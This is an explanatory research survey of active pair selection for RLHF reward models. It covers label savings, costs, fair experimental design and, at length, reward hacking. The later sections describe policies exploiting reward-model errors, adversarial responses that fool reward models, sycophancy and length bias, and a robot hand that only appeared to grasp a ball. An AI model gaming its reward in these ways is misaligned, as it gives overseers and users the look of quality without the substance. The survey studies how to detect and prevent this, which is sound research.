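In *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) tried to find out why the results were so mixed. In one task, balancing a pole on a cart, about 30 labels were enough to learn a good reward model, and choosing pairs by mutual information did no better than choosing at random. Clarke then filled the pool with duplicates, so that about half of each random batch was redundant. Choosing at random now did badly, while choosing by mutual information did about as well as before.

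The rule also beat random selection in a small grid world with one goal square and one lava square. In about 95% of the clips, the program reached neither, so about nine in ten random pairs compared two clips that both had zero reward. Clarke concluded that selection helps if the task needs enough labels for the uncertainty estimates to become useful and the pool contains some informative pairs.

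*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) fits the first condition. On a simulated running robot, selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement scored 41.6 and selecting them at random scored 34.2 when the reward models started with 50 labels. The advantage was smaller with 25 starting labels, which were probably too few to train a useful ensemble, and with 100, which were nearly enough on their own. *LEMUR* (2026) found only a modest gain from an entropy rule on control tasks. The amount of behavior each query covered mattered more than the choice of clips to compare.

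### Pools of 100 responses

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported what they believed were the first substantial gains from careful selection with language models. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a simulator built on the larger Gemini Pro judged a pair selected from them. The labels trained only a reward model and did not change Gemini Nano. To measure progress, the researchers had the reward model pick the best of 100 new responses, then had the simulator compare that pick with an ordinary response from Gemini Nano.

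Double Thompson sampling, which looks for two responses that could each be the best, did best over five runs. It needed about 3,000 labels to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000. A rule that favored responses with high predicted rewards but ignored uncertainty did much worse. Picking the pair with the highest variance worked very well at first but then fell far behind, perhaps because it kept gathering information about responses already known to be poor.

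Random selection faces a hard task in this setup. A random pair from 100 responses includes at least one of the five best only about 10% of the time, and two of the five best only 0.2% of the time. The reward model therefore sees very few of the comparisons it needs in order to pick the best response out of 100. (When *ActiveUltraFeedback* used double Thompson sampling to build training data for DPO, it did worse than random selection.)

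### A tenfold saving with a policy that keeps learning

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also from Google DeepMind, trains the policy along with the reward model. The policy started as a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with supervised fine-tuning, and training used 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and math. A separate reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the annotators by drawing each preference from the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers then measured how often the simulator preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts.

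They compared four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | the original model | random |
| Periodic | a policy retrained every 25,600 labels | random |
| Online | the current policy, updated every 64 labels | random, from sixteen responses |
| Information-directed | the current policy, updated every 64 labels | highest variance, from sixteen responses |

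The information-directed algorithm measures this variance across 100 reward heads. One prompt asked whether a remark about water in food was positive or negative, without giving reasons. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." An annotator's choice between the last two would show which reading of the remark they favor.

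With fewer than 20,000 labels, this algorithm matched offline training with 200,000. The variance rule is essentially the one that did worse in the 2024 experiments. It may work better here because the sixteen responses come from a policy that keeps improving, so the pool contains fewer very poor responses to waste labels on. None of the four algorithms uses double Thompson sampling, so the experiment doesn't show whether it or the variance rule is better in this setting.

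### How much of the saving comes from choosing pairs

The tenfold figure comes from comparing two complete training systems, which differ in much more than how they choose pairs. The online algorithm is a better baseline for judging selection. Like the information-directed algorithm, it updates the policy after every 64 labels and generates sixteen responses per prompt, but it picks two of them at random. It did much better than offline training, and the information-directed algorithm did better still. The paper credits both online learning and selection with enormous gains, but it gives a number only for the whole system. It is therefore unclear how many labels the selection rule saves by itself, though the saving must be smaller than the tenfold figure suggests.

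Some of the gain comes from what the paper calls an "affirmative nudge." Let $p$ be the reward model's estimate of the chance that one response beats another. Ordinarily, the policy update pushes the probability of the first response up or down in proportion to $p-\tfrac12$. The nudge adds a small positive number $\epsilon$:

$$p-\tfrac12+\epsilon.$$

Suppose $p=0.7$ and $\epsilon=0.05$. The nudge raises the push on the better response from +0.20 to +0.25 and the push on the worse one from −0.20 to −0.15.

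Without the nudge, online training improved the policy for a while and then made it much worse. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate prevented this, but the resulting policies were weaker than those trained with the nudge. The paper doesn't explain why the nudge works. One possibility is that, without it, training lowers the probability of bad responses as strongly as it raises the probability of good ones, which shifts probability toward text that no one has judged.

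The two online algorithms also get more use out of each label. They train the policy on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, including responses to 64 extra prompts per round that no annotator sees. The offline algorithm trains its policy on random pairs.

Even the comparison between the two online algorithms doesn't fully isolate the effect of pair selection. The information-directed algorithm has a larger reward head, though the paper found that a larger head didn't help the other algorithms. The queried pair also feeds directly into the policy update, so the choice of pair affects the policy's training as well as the reward model's.

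### Where the thousandfold figure comes from

The paper also projects that a million labels would do as much for the information-directed algorithm as a billion would for offline training. No one ran either experiment. The researchers fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate after $n$ labels,

$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each algorithm. They then extended both curves and compared how many labels each needed to reach the same win rate.

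Under this formula, the projected gain grows as a power of $n$. If the gain is 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed algorithm as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. A gain of 1,000 at a million labels also means that offline training would need a billion labels to match it, which is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment.

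The formula assumes that both win rates keep rising toward 100%. But in the 2024 experiments, every algorithm's win rate seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. Unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured, the thousandfold gain depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

### When random selection was hard to beat

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random selection with one active rule in online DPO. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The annotators were AI judges of very different quality, from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. The same judge supplied the labels and measured the final win rate against the starting model. The researchers also checked general ability on seven standard benchmarks.

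The active rule first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the policy's responses are least predictable. From the responses to these prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which DPO computes from the policy's probabilities.

The second step favors pairs whose outcome the policy predicts with high confidence. It comes from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), where Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues found that such pairs include many confident mistakes, which are especially useful for DPO. Kim and colleagues' formula explains why, since how much a pair changes the policy depends on the gap between the true chance of winning and the chance the policy implies. If the true chance is 60%, the gap is 35 points when the policy implies 95%, but only 10 when it implies 50%. But if the policy's confident predictions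 are right as often as their confidence implies, there is no gap, and the rule picks pairs that provide almost no training signal.

Oh and colleagues tested 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs of each method. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows some of the results, with the change in benchmark accuracy in percentage points.

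| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
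| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.4 | −9.5 |

With the strongest judges, the active rule did worse than random selection. On general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B improved under random selection with all three sizes of GPT-5 as judges, but with the active rule it ended up about where it had started.

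The strongest argument for the active rule is that it sometimes prevented a collapse in general ability. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with the DeBERTa or Beaver judge, average accuracy fell by about 10 to 12 points under random selection and hardly at all under active selection. In one of these runs with Beaver, the model ended up giving only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variation between runs when training is fragile.

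The full results support this only weakly. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points only under random selection in four of the 27 combinations, only under active selection in one, and under both in two. The standard deviations suggest that each of these averages reflects roughly one failed run out of three. Random selection would then have failed in about six of 81 runs and active selection in about three of 81, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

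Active selection also took 181 seconds for each cycle of querying and updating, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Most users would not accept that for a lower win rate. But the experiment tested only one rule, and neither of that rule's two steps measures epistemic uncertainty. The result is therefore good evidence against this rule with models of this size, but much weaker evidence about the variance rule in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*.

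### Why the results conflict

Differences in the candidate pool explain only part of the disagreement. Random selection does badly when informative pairs are rare, as in the lava grid world or a pool of 100 responses where only the best few matter, and well when most pairs are about equally useful. Oh and colleagues think responses from the current policy usually fit the second case. But the sixteen responses in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* also came from the current policy, and selection still helped.

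Oh and colleagues also argue that modern models already know so much that they need little steering, which leaves selection little to improve. *CoAct*'s results are consistent with this. The paper trained a model that initially solved only 23.5% of grade-school math problems. After four rounds, accuracy was 34.6% with random selection and 39.4% with a rule combining entropy and preference certainty, the same approach that failed in online DPO. On harder competition problems, where the model started at 4.6%, random selection was slightly ahead of that rule after the first round. The tasks also differ, since a math answer is right or wrong while preferences about advice are much noisier. No one has varied the starting strength while holding the task fixed, so the explanation remains a guess.

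Careful selection probably also helps more when the developer trains a reward model. A reward model can apply what it learned from one comparison to thousands of unlabeled responses, so a well-chosen label has many chances to help. With DPO, a label directly affects only the two responses in the pair. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* also tried updating the policy without a reward model, but couldn't make this competitive with its online algorithm.

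Both tenfold savings come from simulated annotators. These simulators include label noise. The one that Dwaracherla and colleagues used gives the same answer to a repeated query only about 62% of the time. But its errors all follow the Bradley-Terry curve, so they don't include the mistakes people make when they get tired or skip fact-checking.

Results with human labels are mixed and less impressive. Gleave and Irving found that their selection rules did no better than random selection on human comparisons of summaries. They warned that this might understate what selection can do, because the rules could choose only from ready-made pairs. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) later used the same kind of data and needed 33% fewer labels than random selection, a useful saving but far short of 90%. Its rule combines epistemic uncertainty with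 a preference for varied prompts, so the earlier failure may have been partly due to the rules.

The choice of baseline can change the apparent benefit even more. A new method looks much better against offline training than against online training with random pairs, because the comparison with offline training also includes the benefit of fresh responses. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that fresh labels mattered a lot.

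Results can also look larger or smaller depending on the unit of measurement. Suppose the win rate follows the curve $w(n)$ above with $b=0.1$, and one method has reached 80%. A method one percentage point behind would need about 1.6 times as many labels to catch up, and one five points behind would need about nine times as many. A paper that reports labels saved may therefore seem to contradict one that reports win rates, even when both measured about the same difference.

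### When selection pays for itself

Selection pays for itself when the labels it saves are worth more than the extra responses and computation. Let $c$ be the price of a label, $g$ the cost of generating two responses, and $s$ the cost of generating and scoring a whole pool. Each label then costs $c+g$ with random selection and $c+s$ with active selection, so the share of labels saved has to exceed

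$$1-\frac{c+g}{c+s}.$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts human labels at $2 to $5 per comparison and AI judges at about a tenth of that. Some AI judges cost much less, such as the one-cent judge used by Banerjee and colleagues. The table shows the share of labels that selection has to save to break even if scoring a pool of sixteen responses costs 0.4 cents.

| Price of a label | Responses cost 0.1 cents each | Responses cost 8 cents each |
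|---|---|---|
| $3 (human) | 0.6% | 26% |
| $0.30 (AI judge) | 6% | 71% |
| $0.01 (cheap AI judge) | 60% | 87% |

When humans label the pairs and the model is cheap to run, almost any real saving in labels covers the cost of careful selection. With a judge that costs one cent per label, a developer would usually do better to label more random pairs. If training already generates all sixteen responses, as it does in the online algorithm, selection adds only the cost of scoring them, so it needs to save far fewer labels to break even.

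The twentyfold slowdown adds 172 seconds per cycle, which costs about 14 cents at an illustrative GPU price of $3 per hour. If a cycle covers a batch of 64 labels, that is 0.2 cents per label, which is negligible compared with a $3 human label but a fifth of the price of a one-cent judgment. The delay may matter more than the money if annotators have to wait for the next batch.

Developers also have to build and tune the selection system. Suppose this costs $20,000 and the system saves 20% of the labels. If responses are cheap, the system recovers its cost once the developer would otherwise have bought about 34,000 human labels at $3 each, or about 435,000 AI labels at 30 cents each. At one cent per label, it would never recover its cost. If it saved 90% of the labels, it would break even at about 7,400 human labels.

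Labels haven't always cost much more than computing. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game took about $25 of computing and $36 of labor, for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. But each of their comparisons took only a few seconds, and comparing long chatbot answers usually takes longer.

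### What a fair test has to hold fixed

A fair test changes only how the pairs are chosen. This can be hard to do because a selection rule is usually part of a larger system.

- **The pool and the training procedure.** Random selection should draw from the same pool, and both methods should use the same reward model, number of updates and stabilizing tricks. Otherwise selection gets the credit for a larger pool or an affirmative nudge.
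- **The total number of labels.** The count should include the labels that trained the first reward model and those used for tuning. A rule that saves 2,000 labels after a pilot round of 3,000 has saved nothing.
- **The tuning effort.** Random selection has no settings of its own, but the learning rate and the other training settings should get as much tuning with random pairs as with selected ones.
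- **The annotators and the final judge.** Both methods need the same annotators. A different judge, preferably including some people, should evaluate the results, alongside a check on general ability. The model that produced only empty responses would have passed a test based on its win rate.
- **The kinds of prompts and responses.** *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing selection by disagreement between judges. It compares the selected prompts with an equally large random sample, and also with samples matched on properties such as their initial reward. Selected prompts may have longer responses or simply be harder, and either could explain a gain that has nothing to do with disagreement. Its pilot included only the random comparison.

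The test also needs enough runs. Suppose win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B with random selection and GPT-5-mini as the judge. A researcher would then need about 29 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points, but most experiments on language models have three to five. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* could do 50 runs because it trained only a small reward head on a frozen model. Training a full policy 58 times, 29 for each of two methods, would take far more compute, which is one reason small gains from selection are hard to confirm.

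## Does the choice of comparisons prevent or encourage reward hacking?

A selection rule that kept the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes would be worth using even if it saved no labels. But a rule could also make this exploitation worse, by using labels on text the policy would never write or by teaching the reward model a bias that all the annotators share.

### Why the top-scored response is usually overrated

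Reward hacking can begin without any systematic bias in the reward model. Suppose a pool contains sixteen equally good responses, and the reward model's score for each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the largest of sixteen averages about 1.8. Training makes the top-scored response more probable, and in this pool that is the response the reward model overrates most.

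Whether a comparison exposes this error depends on the pair. The responses are equally good, so the annotator picks each one half the time. The table shows what the reward model predicts at the average scores. The last column gives the odds in favor of "equally good" over the reward model's prediction if each response wins five of ten comparisons.

| Pair | Predicted chance that the higher-scored response wins | Odds after five wins each |
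|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest score | 97% | 61,000 to 1 |
| Highest and an average score | 85% | 32 to 1 |
| Highest and second highest | 62% | 1.3 to 1 |
| Eighth and ninth highest | 54% | 1.03 to 1 |

Comparing two typical responses reveals almost nothing about reward hacking, and a random pair includes the top-scored response only one time in eight. A preference for the lowest-scored response over the highest would contradict the reward model most strongly, but it wouldn't show whether the model had overrated one or underrated the other, and only overrating steers the policy toward a response. Comparing the top-scored response with a typical one gives a result that is easier to interpret.

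The third row is a warning about rules that look for two excellent responses, such as Double Thompson Sampling. If both responses score high because they are long, comparing them says nothing about whether length deserves the score. (Few prompts would ever get ten labels. The test is still practical, because an error about something like length affects many prompts and the answers add up.)

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, relate reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. They study best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose true quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of sixteen responses then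 scores about 2.5 above the mean, half from quality and half from error. A larger pool increases both halves, so with errors like these, sampling more responses keeps improving quality, though by less than the scores suggest.

For true quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to grow as the policy moves away from the responses that annotators compared. A reward model trained only on answers of 100 to 300 words may correctly learn that longer answers in that range are better, then give its highest score to a rambling answer of 3,000 words. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or reverses direction exactly once. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem also allows quality to improve throughout. Their method for finding the turning point needs true quality scores for a sample of responses,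 so it doesn't avoid the cost of judging them.

### How far one set of comparisons can take a policy

The standard measurements of this rise and fall come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Over-optimization is their term for training that keeps raising the learned reward after the true reward has stopped improving. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the annotator and defined the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of them. With reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

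$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. If $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, for example, the true reward peaks at a divergence of about 20 and is back where it started at about 148.

More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced over-optimization, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty acted like stopping early and didn't improve the true reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their training settings. DPO and similar methods, which leave out the reward model, also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits them, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward.

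*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a limit on how much improvement $M$ comparisons can support. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from a simple count. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the policy can't do better than always choosing the best of those. With $p=0.1$, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 4.9. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy adds risk without raising the limit.

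A curve of this square-root-logarithmic form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. But the theorem assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. It also assumes that rewards are independent, so nothing about one response helps predict another's reward. The result therefore doesn't show how much a rule that learns from earlier answers could improve on the limit.

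### Fresh comparisons in every round

A common remedy is to retrain the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest responses. Gao and colleagues calculate that if $k$ rounds cover equal parts of the distance $d$ and every round follows the same curve, the true reward should be higher than after a single round by $b\,d\log k$. In the example above, four rounds would raise it from 0 to about 6.8 at the distance where a single round had lost all its gains. This forecast is very optimistic because it assumes that the fourth round works as well as the first.

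*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF directly. A 410-million-parameter policy went through four rounds, each with new comparisons on 1,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons, and reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from those labels. The researchers varied what each round carried over from earlier ones.

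| What the next round inherits | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | only the newest, a sample from all rounds, or all of them | keeping all worked best |
| Reward models | only the newest, or several combined | little difference with the small reward model, more benefit from combining larger ones |
| Starting policy | the original, the latest, or a mixture | the original was most reliable |

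In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed above zero even at high divergence for policies that restarted from the original policy. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimization remained regardless of what the researchers carried over from one round to the next.

The version that kept only the newest comparisons prevented the collapse, even though its fourth reward model learned from no more comparisons than the first. So it matters which responses annotators compare, as well as how many comparisons they make. Keeping every comparison worked even better, but by the fourth round it used four times as much data. The experiment did not test rules for selecting responses from a pool, because each pair was two draws from the current policy.

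Policies that continued from the latest version over-optimized again in the second round, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to lost variety in the policy's responses. New comparisons can correct the reward model, but they don't undo what the policy has already learned. If the policy writes nearly the same response every time, there is also little to compare.

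Frequent updates are no guarantee either, since the policy in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* still collapsed without the affirmative nudge.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to keep the reward model current without new labels. They add the policy's internal activations to its input, then train the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scored responses in each group, treating its own ranking as correct. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. This pair would be the most revealing one in the pool of sixteen if an annotator judged it, but here an overrated top response is simply treated as correct. The gains therefore probably come from the activations rather than from catching such errors.

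### A direct test on tasks with known hacks

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports the most direct test of which comparisons stop reward hacking. It starts with flawed, hand-written rewards for four simulated control tasks. In one, a program should water tomatoes, but the reward counts how many look watered, and stepping on a sprinkler square makes them all look watered. In another, the reward is the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars raise it by blocking an on-ramp so that other cars can't merge. The other two tasks involve insulin doses and pandemic lockdowns.

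In each round, their method trains a policy on the current reward, compares its behavior with a reference policy's, and learns a correction to the reward. When an answer contradicts the original reward, the method favors lowering the reward of the rejected behavior over raising that of the preferred one.

The main alternative also learned a correction, but it compared pairs of behaviors from the current policy, choosing those with the most uncertain outcomes. Even with the same training objective, it needed more labels in every task except traffic. This is good evidence for comparing a suspect policy with a reference, but weaker evidence against selecting by uncertainty, because the alternative also had a different pool of pairs to choose from. If the current policy always exploits the sprinkler, both behaviors in every pair show the same hack, and no selection rule can find a pair that contrasts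 the hack with other behavior.

Even a randomly initialized policy worked as the reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, if the answers are correct and cover every relevant pair, the trained policy is at least as good as the reference once it stops changing. If it were worse, some comparison would contradict the reward. The experiments used simulated labels and three runs per method. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

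These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that comparing a language model with an outdated version of itself slowed its improvement. The difference is whether the policy is actually better than its opponent. Suppose the reward model predicts that the policy wins 95% of comparisons with the reference. If that is correct, the answers add little information. If the policy is hacking the reward model and wins only three of ten comparisons, the chance of a result like that under the prediction was less than one in ten million. Comparing with a reference is therefore useful for detecting a hack, but it does little to improve a policy that is already well ahead.

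### Optimism for queries, pessimism for training

An uncertain reward estimate can be a reason to query a response and also a reason not to train on it. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 2 ± 0.3 and response B has 1 ± 2. An optimistic score is the top of each range, and a pessimistic score is the bottom. The last column shows how often the best policy would produce B if the reference policy produced both equally often and $\beta$ were 1.

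| Score | A | B | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2.3 | 3.0 | 67% |
| Plain estimate | 2.0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| Pessimistic | 1.7 | −1.0 | 6% |

A system can use the optimistic score to select B for annotation and the pessimistic score to keep the policy from relying on B in the meantime, because choosing a query and training the policy are separate decisions. If new comparisons put B at 2.8 ± 0.3, its pessimistic score rises to 2.5 and the policy can safely switch to it. If they put B at −0.5 ± 0.3, even its optimistic score is below A's, and the rule stops selecting B for comparison.

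*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this separation explicit for general control problems. It uses an optimistic policy only to gather data and trains a separate, risk-averse policy as the final product. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses a milder separation for language models. It chooses pairs using uncertainty estimates, but trains the policy on reward estimates that are not adjusted up or down for uncertainty.

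Many theoretical algorithms use the same optimistic reward to train the policy and to choose comparisons. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), each new policy is optimized for that reward and also supplies one of the two responses that the annotator compares. New labels correct any overrating, but only until the budget runs out. The last policy has been trained to favor responses that nobody has checked, and in the example above it would produce B two-thirds of the time even though B has the lower estimated reward. The developer can avoid this by retraining the policy without the bonus after the last label, before deploying it.

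Some bonuses are harmless only because they have no effect. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that a bonus of the form given earlier for XPO and similar methods leaves the set of resulting policies unchanged, because adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt raises the bonus without encouraging any exploration. For the bonus to encourage exploration, a method must first fix this offset, for example by measuring rewards relative to those of common responses, as XPO's practical version in effect does.

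The evidence for pessimistic methods is more direct. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly takes the response the reward model scores highest among $n$ samples and lowers its score relative to a reference response, while requiring the reward model to keep predicting the annotators' answers well. On a summarization task, best-of-$n$ sampling with the adjusted reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%. The method uses the same kind of pair as the second row of the first table, a top-scored response and an ordinary one, but it assumes that the top score is too high instead of asking an annotator to compare them.

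Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model alone and change how much each response affects the policy. Training raises the probability of responses that score above their group's average and lowers the rest. The method calculates how far the reward model's final-layer weights would have to move before a response switched sides,

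$$\Delta=\frac{|\text{score}-\text{group average}|}{\|\phi-\bar\phi\|},$$

where $\phi$ is the response's feature list and $\bar\phi$ is the group's average. A response that scores 1 above average with features at a distance of 2 gets 0.5. With the same score and a distance of 10, it gets only 0.1, and the method gives it less weight. (For the most fragile responses, it even reverses the update.) This achieved the best win rates in most tests on summaries and general instructions. The same number could also help select responses to query, since an unusual response with a fragile score is worth checking.

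A policy that is too pessimistic avoids good responses that are unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues prove their guarantee only for policies whose responses the comparisons represent well, so a pessimistic policy is limited to the kinds of responses that earlier queries covered. This limit is the best argument for combining pessimism with optimistic queries, but none of these studies tests the combination on a language model.

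### Searching for responses that fool the reward model

A developer can also search for overrated responses deliberately. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scores above average and another scores very low. They attacked three of the best reward models of the time and found crude weaknesses. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron 70B to long text with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. Four people judged the results, and the attacks succeeded in 100% of cases against the Skywork model, 83% against Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% against Nemotron 340B. Over-training a policy on one reward model succeeded about 20% of the time.

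The researchers then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data of a different reward model, pairing each one with an ordinary response that they assumed was better. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. Policies trained on the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. The main benefit was stability, since the best policy was only slightly better than with ordinary training in the simulated test with known true rewards.

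Two rounds took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the extra computing costs about $1,300, while human labels for the 1,000 pairs would cost $3,000 at $3 each. Assuming the answers instead of collecting labels saves that $3,000, but the assumption isn't always right. With Nemotron 340B, people didn't confirm about a fifth of the attacks. A developer could have annotators check a sample and keep the assumed answers only if the annotators agree with nearly all of them.

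The study also found that disagreement between reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with true quality among the adversarial responses, but only −0.05 among ordinary ones, so penalizing disagreement among ordinary responses mostly adds noise. The search still misses any response that both reward models overrate. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same problem with ensembles, where policies kept exploiting superficial features whenever all the members rewarded them.

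A rule that seeks out disagreement could use up the label budget on gibberish. The risk depends on whether the rule selects responses or generates them. A rule that picks from sixteen samples of the current policy can show annotators only what that policy already writes, and the high-variance pair described earlier, "positive" against "Neutral.", was readable. A policy trained to maximize disagreement can write text that the current policy would not, as the adversarial responses show. Using more than about 1,000 of those responses made the final policy worse, probably because they were too similar to one another.

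Even within an ordinary pool, a variance rule may pair the wrong responses. Suppose the rewards of ordinary responses are uncertain by 0.3 and those of two odd responses by 2, with independent errors. The difference in reward is then uncertain by 2.8 between the two odd responses, 2.0 between an odd and an ordinary one, and 0.4 between two ordinary ones, so the rule compares the two odd responses. But if the reward model overrates both by 3, the errors cancel, and the answer gives no evidence that either is worse than ordinary text. Requiring one ordinary response in such pairs would fix this. The adversarial training and the control-task experiments both compare suspect behavior with ordinary behavior, but neither tests this fix in a language model's candidate pool.

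### Flaws that annotators share

Every remedy so far relies on annotators to recognize a bad response. In most of these experiments, the simulated annotator always can, because it also defines what counts as good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between what annotators choose and what people want. They mention a robot hand, trained on human comparisons, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Asking annotators to compare more clips from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake.

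*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy (flattery or agreement with whatever the user believes) and a preference for long answers among the flaws that RLHF can amplify. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes reward models that favor longer responses even when they are no more helpful. The right comparisons can correct this bias if annotators don't share it and the reward model learned it only because good answers in its data happened to be long. A few hundred pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse should be enough to teach the model the difference between length and quality.

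If annotators share the preference, a good selection rule lets the reward model learn the flaw from fewer labels. Suppose annotators add 0.5 to a response's reward for every standard deviation of extra length, which no user wants. Even a perfect reward model of the annotators would include this bonus. If lengths under the reference policy follow a bell curve and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy for that reward writes responses five standard deviations longer on average. The preference is small in any single comparison, but training magnifies it. *AutoRule* (2025) cites a study in which policies trained to maximize length alone performed about as well as those trained on a learned reward model, which suggests that the usual evaluations also favor longer responses.

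An AI annotator can share flaws with the reward model it is supposed to correct. In the adversarial study, people judged 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B successful, but the AI judge Llama 405B judged only 24% successful. For the other two reward models, which were not built on Llama, the same judge confirmed 99% and 82% of the attacks. These results cover one judge and one related reward model, and the researchers counted only verdicts that the judge repeated when they swapped the order of the responses. Still, the results are a reason to check for hacks with a person or an annotator from a different model family.

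One defense against a known flaw, such as a preference for length, is to compare only responses that match on that feature. If both responses in every pair have the same length, the comparisons provide no information about length, so training should not create a preference for it in a reward model that starts without one. The heading experiment by Geng and colleagues supports this for DPO: training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the policy's use of headings almost unchanged. Selecting pairs by uncertainty would work against this defense, because the effect of length would stay uncertain and the rule would keep selecting pairs that differ in it. Matching also discards legitimate preferences about length. The direct alignment study found that correcting for length in the training objective did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

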